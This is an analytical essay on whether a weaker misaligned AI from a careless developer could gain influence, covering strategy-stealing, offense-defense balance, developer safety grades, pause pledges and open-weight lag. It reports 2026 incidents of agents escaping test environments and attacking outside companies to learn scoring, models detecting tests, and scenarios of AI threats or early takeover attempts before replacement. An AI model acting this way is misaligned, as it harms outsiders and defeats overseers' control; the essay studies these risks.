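In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the main theoretical reason to think a weak misaligned AI would stay weak. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Christiano assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain about as much influence. This influence has to be flexible, meaning that people can decide later how to use it, because they don't yet know what they will want.

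The conclusion follows from an argument by another researcher, Jessica Taylor. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources and each as effective as the misaligned AI, there are 100 equal competitors. By symmetry, each should expect an equal share of the final influence, so the AI ends up with 1% and the humans keep 99%. The name comes from game theory, where in some games the first player could use any winning strategy the second player might have.

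If a misaligned AI gathers resources by trading shares, for example, an aligned AI can copy it by trading in the same way and paying the profits to its owner. Copying is often unnecessary because, as Christiano notes, a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may be able to build powerful AIs but not align them, in which case building one is a good strategy only for someone who wants what misaligned AIs want. But anyone optimistic about the leading labs has already assumed this problem is solved. In a comment on Christiano's post, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind agreed that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and weren't fighting each other would probably keep their share. He was less sure how the world would get into that position. One possibility he offered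 was that people mostly solve alignment but still create some misaligned AIs by accident, which is very close to the situation examined here.

Several of the other exceptions would still help a weak AI, and the most worrying involve threats. An AI that doesn't care whether people survive can threaten to release an engineered plague, and humans can't copy that strategy because they would be among the victims. In one of Christiano's examples, a group with 1% of the power threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. He has no strong view on how serious this problem is, but says it could be a big deal.

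People are also open to manipulation. If an aligned AI takes its goals from what its owner wants, an attacker can redirect the AI by changing the owner's mind. To prevent this, owners might have to cut off most contact with other people, which few would accept. Misaligned AIs with simple goals may also make deals with each other more easily than people do, so several small ones could form a group more effective than any human one.

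A misaligned AI might also gain influence by being more patient than humans, investing everything it has in the future while they spend most of what they have on living well now. If the AI starts with 1% and humans invest only a tenth of their 99%, they put in 9.9 units against its 1, and its share of influence rises to about 9%. Christiano thinks such an advantage would arise only once, and that a majority could take some of it back, for example by taxing savings.

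The 1% might also be too low a starting point. In the comments, Christiano worried about people who give their resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. He added that even if researchers understand alignment, many people may not try to achieve it, and whatever values their methods produce will gain influence. A thousand careless companies that each give the same faulty model control of their accounts could have a far larger effect than one such company.

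Wei Dai, a frequent critic of these ideas, objected that an AI that defers to people will also respect their mistakes, and that it isn't clear how the AI can copy a subtle strategy its owner can't understand. Christiano replied that the owner could give a much broader instruction, asking the AI to acquire flexible influence and leave the owner in control of it.

Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to act on. In a poll attached to the post, 23 readers gave their probability that he was right about this, and the median was 28%. Byrnes gave 20% and Finnveden 21%.

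The argument works only if aligned AIs hold most of the resources, and the strongest reason to expect this is the leading labs' lead in computing power. A lab with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many copies of the same model, or let each copy work on a problem for longer. A leading lab could have thousands of times as much computing power as a small firm. But only the computing power that owners assign to defence counts. If aligned AIs hold 99% of the world's chips and spend a hundredth of their time on security, they use slightly less computing power for defence than a misaligned AI that puts its whole 1% into attack.

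### Ordinary defences and slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the future will involve contests of this kind. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a tool that people can keep under control. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to become much more productive, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around the production line. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are two years old and no longer describe current use, though the point about redesigning organisations doesn't depend on them.

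Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption also limits misaligned AI, because organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tries to steal them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. A deceptive AI might pass such tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research might settle the question.

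They think the main protection should lie outside the model. Spam filters, limits on what each account can access and screening of orders for biological materials work in much the same way whether the attacker is a criminal or a misaligned AI. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers can exploit them. This is a large advantage when developers are careless, because a power company can secure its network without knowing who trained the AI that might attack it.

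The argument is weaker for an AI that can gain access without permission. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had not first tested them on less important jobs. Slow adoption can also hurt defenders. A hospital that takes ten years to reorganise around AI may be just as slow to install AI security, while an attacker can use the latest tools without anyone's approval.

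Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison of cars with social media raises another difficulty. When a car fails, people can usually trace the harm to the manufacturer, and the risk to its reputation encourages safety. The harm from social media is so hard to trace that researchers still argue about it, and regulators have been slow to act. A misaligned AI that crashes a customer's website resembles a faulty car, but one that quietly biases its advice for years is more like social media, and neither its developer nor its customers would have much reason to correct it.

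### Where attack is easier

The answer also varies by domain. The following table summarises Barten and Martin's estimates of the balance in six domains. They call the estimates speculative and used AI to write part of their analysis, so the table is best read as a set of informed guesses.

| Domain | Balance today | How AI could help attackers | How AI could help defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours attack | Designing new pathogens quickly | Faster detection, and countermeasures made in many places |
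| Computer networks | Moderately favours attack | Finding security holes, copying itself | Automatic patching, mathematical proof that code is sound |
| Persuasion of the public | Unclear, perhaps favours attack | Mass propaganda | Tools that check claims and detect manipulation |
| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear | Arguments tailored to one person's weaknesses | AI advisers that warn of manipulation |
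| Physical security | Depends on context | Better drones, new weapons | Surveillance, rapid response, sturdier infrastructure |
| Economic competition | Uncertain | Earning or stealing resources | Doing the work first, so that attackers can't earn from it |

Their view that attackers have the edge in computer networks is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about cybersecurity, because they are estimating the present balance, while Narayanan and Kapoor are predicting how AI will change it. Barten and Martin observe that aligned AIs competing economically can take only the legal opportunities. An attacker can also steal, and may not need much money anyway.

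They recommend several imperfect layers of defence, so that one layer catches what another misses. They also state that if attackers can win in one domain, and that win is enough for a takeover, strength in the other domains doesn't help. They call this the single domain theorem. If a domain has three independent layers of defence and each misses 20% of attacks, only 0.8% of attacks get through all three. An attacker who tries each of five such domains once succeeds in at least one about 4% of the time. With a single layer in each domain, the figure would be 67%.

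So defenders are better off with more layers and worse off with more domains. The theorem is true almost by definition, and the disagreement is over which domains are enough for a takeover. An AI that could make a sufficiently deadly pathogen might be able to take over with that ability alone. An AI that was only good at propaganda probably couldn't, because it would still need people to act for it while other AIs argued the opposite.

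### When a late and weaker AI would still matter

A misaligned AI that arrives after the leaders and has fewer resources could still gain influence if any of the following conditions holds.

Some harmful acts may require only a certain level of ability, even when the defenders are more capable. For example, an AI with enough skill to design a deadly pathogen is dangerous even if a thousand other AIs have more. Aligned AIs can raise the required level by preparing vaccines and screening DNA orders. The lag between the leading developers and the others determines how long the aligned AIs have to prepare.

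A misaligned AI may be able to gain concessions by making a credible threat, even if it has no prospect of victory. It would have to survive long enough to make the threat, and others would have to believe it would carry it out. The possibility of such conflict is one reason people give for hedging.

The misaligned AI may hold a key position. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* reports that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The plotters in that report are human, but a mediocre AI that ran an army's drones would have a similar opportunity, unlike a far more capable AI with access only to a company's customer emails.

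Aligned AIs may hold back from defending against a misaligned one. Their owners might put selling services ahead of paying for defence, or fail to agree on who should act, and a court might need months to authorise a shutdown. A misaligned AI that stayed hidden could use this time to grow, and careless users could speed its growth by giving it money and access.

Such an AI might act even while it is weak. Barten and Martin cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that a model which expects its developer to replace it within months may act as soon as it has any chance of success. Waiting would mean certain failure, so even a small chance could be worth taking. Most such attempts would presumably fail, but one that used a known pathogen or cyberattacks on power grids could do enormous damage first.

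## Observation: how developers' safety practices differ, and what competition does to them

The theoretical examples used invented chances of failure, and the real chances are unknown. But outsiders can compare how carefully developers work. The most systematic comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The index grades large AI companies twice a year.

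For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, mostly from public documents such as research papers and model cards (the reports companies publish about new models). They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University, then gave each company a grade from A to F in the domains they knew best. The experts graded against fixed standards instead of ranking the companies, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

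The table gives the results overall and for three of the domains. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are Chinese, Mistral is French, and the others belong to American firms.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
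| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Part of the institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, but a C+ requires a score of 2.3 and OpenAI scored just below that. The top three companies average about 2.3, and the other six average 0.75.

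Much of this gap comes from the risk assessment grades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models for dangerous abilities, document their methods and let outside groups test the models too. The reviewers found little or nothing to assess at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. Five of the nine companies have a safety framework, which is a published plan for what the company will do if its models become dangerous. Some of these plans are weak. xAI's plan sets thresholds for danger but has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's own Safety Advisory Group.

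Existential safety is the domain most relevant to misalignment. It covers a company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of models in internal use, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three, which did better only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". So the companies that optimists expect to succeed haven't persuaded this panel that they know how to control such AI. Most of the others have barely started, although the reviewers gave Meta some credit for beginning to take the risks seriously.

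### What the grades measure

Companies control most of the information available to the institute. The institute admits that it often can't tell poor safety work from good work that a company keeps private, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It sent all nine companies a survey to fill some of the gaps, but xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer.

The grades also partly reflect how far a company cooperates with the institute and shares its views. One of the 37 indicators is whether the company completed the survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share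 its concerns. These indicators are a small part of the total and could hardly explain the gap between Anthropic's and Mistral's grades.

Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open-weight developers, because businesses that use its models can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a reasonable reply for safeguards, since a hospital and a games studio want different ones. It's less convincing for misalignment, because a business that downloads a model is usually less able than Mistral to find out whether the model has goals of its own.

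Even a complete record of a company's practices wouldn't show whether its models are aligned. A company with an F might release a well-behaved model by copying a good method from someone else's paper, and a company with excellent procedures might overlook a deceptive model. The Index comes closest to judging the models themselves in its current-harms domain, which includes tests of honesty under pressure and resistance to misuse. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai got a C- there, ahead of Meta's D-. But these grades also reflect scandals, such as the child-safety failures that led to a $375 million jury finding against Meta, and many of the tests measure how well models resist harmful users.

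Other researchers have tested models directly and found a similar order. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the Chinese organisation Concordia AI has scored 47 advanced models on capability and safety, and Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI has measured how hard it is to break models' safeguards. Both put OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of everyone else. Without these two companies, according to the article, most of the difference between American and Chinese developers disappears. The difference also shrinks in the Index, but by less. Its American companies average 1.04 points more than its Chinese ones, or 0.59 points more without OpenAI and Anthropic. American developers as a group are therefore not much safer than Chinese ones, and the careless developer in the claim could come from either country or from another one.

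Strong safeguards are not evidence of alignment, however, and safeguards may be improving faster than alignment. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported from its first-quarter monitoring that protection against misuse was improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

The Index is good evidence that some companies take more care than others, but it doesn't measure how much their chances of deploying a misaligned AI differ. The grades would be the same whether the bottom six were twice as likely as the top three to deploy one or ten times as likely. The Index also covers only nine companies, all large or prominent, and doesn't grade start-ups that fine-tune someone else's model.

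### Published safety tests

Chinese developers publish few results from safety tests. Besides the failing grades in the Index, the evidence includes a count by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm that reviewed the releases of nine Chinese companies from 2021 to September 2026. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the firm searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for a specific result on a named model, such as how often it refused harmful requests or whether it leaked private data. The firm did not count general statements that a company had tested a model, and it did not count a main model's result towards smaller or larger versions. By press accounts, only a small minority of releases met this standard.

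That method penalizes companies that release many versions. A developer that tests one model thoroughly and then publishes it in ten sizes would score one out of ten. SemiAnalysis warned against using the results to rank companies, and stressed that a company may have run tests without publishing them. It also gave no comparable figures for American developers, as a Reuters report in The Indian Express noted in October.

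The same Reuters report also found that no major Chinese developer had released an advanced text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding depends less on how one counts versions. The missing loss-of-control tests matter most to anyone worried about misalignment.

Some of the evidence exists but is not public. Chinese regulators collect information about training data, algorithms and safety controls when they inspect developers, according to Compliance Week. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAICT, a state research academy, has run safety tests with Chinese companies since April 2024. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that reviewers for the previous Index praised China's binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents,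 which gave Chinese firms stronger accountability than Western ones in some respects. But these rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, so a developer could obey all of them without checking whether its model deceives its testers.

Chinese practice has also changed since the institute stopped collecting evidence in June. In August, Inferential Gap (2026), in *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety*, credited Z.ai with two of the most significant safety moves by any Chinese developer: a billion-dollar bet on interpretability (research into how models work internally) and a staged release of its GLM-5.3 model. On 1 December, Thorbecke (2026) wrote in a Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a sideshow.

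Two days later DeepSeek, which had failed the Index partly because it had no risk policy, published one. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that the policy covers four dangers, including loss of human control, and makes the release of model weights depend on a risk assessment. DeepSeek will test models meant for download without the protections of its online service. Inc. Russia adds that the more capable models will need approval from an internal ethics committee. This is a large change from five months earlier, in July, when DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that even its strongest models would be open, according to AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*.

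The policy would probably raise DeepSeek's grade in the next Index, but it may not change what DeepSeek does when a rival is about to release a better model. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had already signed safety commitments in December 2024. One Index reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic".

### Pledges to pause

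Race models predict that developers take fewer precautions when they have close rivals. Pledges to pause are a good place to look for this effect, because pausing hurts a company most when its competitors carry on.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had promised that the company would stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Index reviewers describe what remains as a commitment to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.

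The reviewers found the same tendency at three other leading companies. OpenAI's updated framework lets the company relax its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and Meta has also retreated from its own. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

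Pledges that depend on competitors are fragile even if every company is sincere. Suppose four companies each promise to take strict precautions as long as the other three do. If one relaxes, the others can follow without breaking their promises. A company may also relax because it wrongly believes that a rival already has. An unconditional pledge has neither problem, but a company that keeps one may fall behind a less careful rival.

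That last point is a respectable reason for the change, and it fits Karnofsky's view that cautious developers have to stay powerful. Anthropic could weaken a pledge for this reason and still care about safety. But the new conditions explicitly mention competitors, so it is hard to deny that competition played a part.

In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on developers to slow AI development together, but he argued that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be and got no clear answer. She suspects no lead will ever feel large enough, because people keep finding new reasons to think China is catching up. If she's right, a promise to slow down once the lead is safe would never take effect.

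China showed no interest in Amodei's proposal. Its state newspaper *China Daily* called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the consultancy Trivium, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that Chinese progress is the problem.

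Individual researchers reason in a similar way. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own skills within a year. Liu writes that if he slacked off or sabotaged the training, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He is writing about his job, not alignment, but a small developer deciding whether to delay a release for safety tests could reason in much the same way.

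Russell, one of the Index reviewers, takes the most pessimistic view of the weakened pledges. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, he says that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That claim goes further than the evidence, because a company that has allowed itself to continue may still stop, as OpenAI did several times in the second half of the year.

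### Pauses that did happen

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks. It disclosed the pause on 18 August, along with new development standards (Last Week in AI, 2026). The Associated Press reported that the company paused training of its latest models in September, and linked the decision to incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, September 2026). Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026).

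These decisions came at a time of intense competition and presumably cost a lot of money. They show that a leading lab will sometimes hold back without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's reasons for holding back are less clear. On 23 July two members of Congress had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. On 3 August fifteen state attorneys general had ordered OpenAI to preserve all its records of the Hugging Face incident. A company in that position has good reasons to look careful, and a small developer whose failures never make the news would feel much less of this pressure.

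The most informative case is the release that OpenAI shelved after testing the model for unintended behaviour and finding some. A developer that ran no such tests might have released the model unchanged, as it might have the early versions of Claude Opus 4.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, and it kept Mythos Preview, which is exceptionally good at finding security flaws, out of general release. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic will give up business for safety, but they are only indirect evidence of how it would handle a misaligned model, because both were about what people might do with an AI.

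### Customers and regulators

Competition can also make developers more careful, because hardly any customer wants an AI that ignores instructions. If one company's agents delete files or lie about their work, its customers can switch to a company whose agents don't. Governments can also fine a developer or order it to withdraw a product.

These forces already shape commercial AI. Customers and laws may never stop mattering if powerful AI arrives as a long series of slightly better products, rather than in the single step some people imagine, where the first team to get there chooses its goals. In that case, a chief executive's attitudes would matter much less than the market and laws around the company. Mistral's leaders may play down the danger of advanced AI, as the Index reviewers complain, but they would still have to sell products that businesses can control.

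This is a strong argument that most developers will *want* aligned AI, but it doesn't show that they'll be able to build it. It usually assumes that someone has already solved the technical problem. That assumption is fair for the claim about careless developers, which supposes that the leading labs have succeeded. Their success would supply a method, and customers would give other developers a reason to use it.

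But customers can punish only the faults they notice. They'll notice within a day if an agent deletes the wrong files, but they may never notice that it flatters them, and may even prefer an agent that does. One Index reviewer said alignment was arguably working "too well" in cases of psychosis and suicide linked to chatbots, because the system was so eager to please. A developer that trained its models only on customers' approval could end up with an AI that is good at winning approval, whatever its other goals are.

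Customers who want AI they can control may also want it to have fewer restrictions. xAI has committed to military work "without ideological constraints", and an army that buys such a system expects it to obey orders. So the market may make misaligned AI less common while making it easier for harmful people to get obedient AI.

Recent events in China show how quickly regulation can work. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed adding 40 items to its list of controlled exports, many related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must register exports of these technologies while the government considers the final rules. The draft would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that by November, Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing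 it, and Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Developers thus responded within weeks, but to the danger the government had named. Making a model worse at hacking limits the harm it could do if it were misaligned, which helps with containment, but doesn't make it less likely to be misaligned. China's official safety guidance mentions AI that deceives its testers or acquires resources without permission, but the October Reuters report cites SemiAnalysis as finding that the guidance creates no binding duties tied to what a model can do. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* reports that the Chinese government imposes many safeguards by law, while American companies rely more on voluntary commitments, but that the Chinese safeguards focus more on controllability, security and compliance than on AI with objectives of its own.

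The evidence on American and European law is also mixed. The US government can act fast. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model on national security grounds, days after its release. Several companies also published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. Yet Mistral, which is based in Europe, where AI law is most developed, came last in the Index.

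Market incentives for safety are weakest for developers with few customers and little to lose. A university group, a hobbyist or a secret government project doesn't depend on paying users' approval. A start-up with three months of money left may risk releasing a product that an established company would hold back. Market pressure could greatly reduce the average chance of failure while barely affecting these developers.

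### The 2026 incidents and the premise

The argument assumes that the leading labs succeed, but several events of 2026 make this harder to take for granted. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). They seemed to have joined mainly to understand how the test was scored.

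This looks like misalignment by the definition used here. OpenAI wanted the agents to complete a test inside a closed environment, but the agents tried to better understand the scoring at the expense of an outside company. Their motive was narrow and would presumably have ended with the test, which is very different from seeking lasting power. Still, an agent that cares about its score above everything else could do a lot of damage in a more important job.

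Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own, in which its models breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). These are harder to classify, because a breach alone doesn't show whether the model knew its target was real. A model that attacks a real company because it thinks the company is part of the exercise has made a mistake that better engineering can prevent. If it realises the target is real and attacks anyway, the problem is its goals.

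Developers outside the leading labs have had similar trouble. Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that evaluates advanced models. Ding and Anderson report that, unlike the models in some of the other incidents, it did not try to break into other companies' websites. The researchers concluded that it lacked cybersecurity controls. The Index mentions an incident at Alibaba Cloud in which an AI agent acted without permission, and its reviewers thought the company had handled the incident properly.

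None of this contradicts the claim, which is about what would happen if the leading labs succeeded. Most of the incidents took place during testing, when developers expect to find faults, though they did affect outsiders. But someone who was 90% confident in the leading labs at the start of the year has reason to be less confident now. As that confidence falls, the original case for hedging, as a backup in case labs fail to align their own AI, becomes more important than the extension to careless developers.

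Failure at a leading lab would raise the estimated risk from other developers more than success would lower it. In the earlier invented example of 20 developers who share an alignment method, success at all four leading labs raises the chance that the method works from 50% to only 60%. If at least one of those labs deploys a misaligned AI, that chance drops to about 5%, because failures are so rare when the method works. The chance of at least one failure among the other 16 developers then rises from 45% to 77%. A fault that a lab catches in testing is much weaker evidence than a failed deployment, so the 2026 incidents justify a smaller revision in the same direction.

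The Hugging Face case is also somewhat encouraging about containment, because the company could investigate an attack by a leading lab's agents without relying on that lab's own AI. It used a Chinese AI model to work out what had happened.

### What goes unreported

A list of known incidents makes the most open companies look the worst. Suppose two developers each have ten serious incidents in a year, but one reports eight and the other reports one. Anyone who counts reported incidents will conclude that the first developer is eight times as dangerous, even though the two have identical records. The Index has the opposite bias because it rewards disclosure, so the first developer would probably score higher there.

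Incidents also come to light only if somebody runs the tests. The public knows about Kimi K3's behaviour because a British institute examined it. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, researchers have built most of the infrastructure for such evaluations around models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and few independent groups systematically test Chinese ones. As the article's title says, Chinese models are also learning to detect tests. A model that recognises a test can behave better during it than in ordinary use, so even a developer that runs the usual checks may get a reassuring result from an unsafe model.

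Governments may add to the imbalance. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could turn Beijing against open-weight releases, and that it would then withhold information about what had happened, as it did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. This is one analyst's prediction, but it is a reason not to treat silence from Chinese developers as evidence of safety. Secrecy is also a problem outside China. When the UK AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it could not verify that the final version of the safeguards worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

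Small developers are the hardest to observe. They rarely publish model cards or receive surveys from the Future of Life Institute, and government testers have little reason to examine their products. If one had already deployed a mildly misaligned AI, its customers might have mistaken the odd behaviour for a bug, without anyone else hearing about it.

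## Observation: how soon capable models reach other developers and the public

A small developer can download a powerful model that it could never train from scratch. How much damage its mistakes could do therefore depends largely on how close the best open-weight models are to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is also how long defenders have to prepare.

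### The measured lag

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models of any kind. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the last day when no model scored clearly higher. On average, that day was four months earlier.

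The result depends heavily on what "clearly better" means. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model must instead have a higher main score, the lag grows to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, which is above GPT-5 from the previous August (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). By main score alone, Kimi was at least five months behind when it came out. But a two-point difference could easily be chance, so Kimi may count as having caught up with Gemini under the looser test.

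Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points between the best open and closed models. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart, so four months looks like a low estimate.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking ability and found that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months. For each open model, AISI looked for an older closed model that did about equally well, and counted the months between their release dates. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June 2026 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which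 was almost seven months older.

The table includes both older and newer estimates. The 3.4-month figure comes from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The two autumn figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| What the tests measure | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
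| General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| General ability, on another index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Hacking | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking | Summer 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking, on another set of tests | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag has shrunk in AISI's tests and grown slightly in Epoch AI's, so there is no clear trend over the past year. Some earlier lags were longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on one benchmark, it took more than a year for an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4.

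These figures are for the best open models, which are often too large for a hobbyist's computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models within a year. A start-up that can rent a few powerful chips may therefore be about half a year behind the leading labs, and someone working at home perhaps a year.

### From test scores to dangerous ability

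Epoch AI gives two reasons why the lag in dangerous ability may be longer than the lag in test scores. First, open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. Second, leading labs don't always release their best models, and Epoch can't score a model without enough public results.

Tests of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, support this. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint project of the British institute and its American counterpart, found the model significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models. On one test, which used 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but couldn't manage the hardest stages of an attack, according to The Decoder. The article suggests that distillation,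 or training a model on another model's outputs, may explain the gap. If so, a model could come close to its rivals on familiar tests while lacking some of their deeper skills.

We also can't tell from past lags how long open models will take to match today's best closed models. AISI warns that its figures don't predict when an open model will equal Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured. In June GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, the level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model had scored 60.

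On the other hand, an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the job. Epoch AI reported in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them, whereas a determined attacker would.

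At advertised rates, one long run of AISI's network test cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could afford about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help only if the failures are partly due to chance, and V4-Pro did worse on that test than an older closed model that was not among the best of its time. But a misaligned AI that is cheap to run could operate many more copies of itself for the same money, which might partly make up for its weakness.

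A closed model's ability may also be hard to use for an attack, because its developer can monitor requests and ban users. Kimi K3 helped the testers with hacking without objection. A criminal may find a model that complies but is six months out of date more useful than a better one that refuses. Monitoring could also reveal a closed model misbehaving on its own initiative, whereas an open model might run on a private server that nobody monitors.

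AISI says the hacking figures don't support conclusions about other abilities. An open model might be seven months behind at breaking into networks but much closer at persuasion, or much further behind at designing pathogens.

### What release does

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies or control what other people do with them. Anyone with a copy can train it further, remove its refusals, pass it on or run it in secret.

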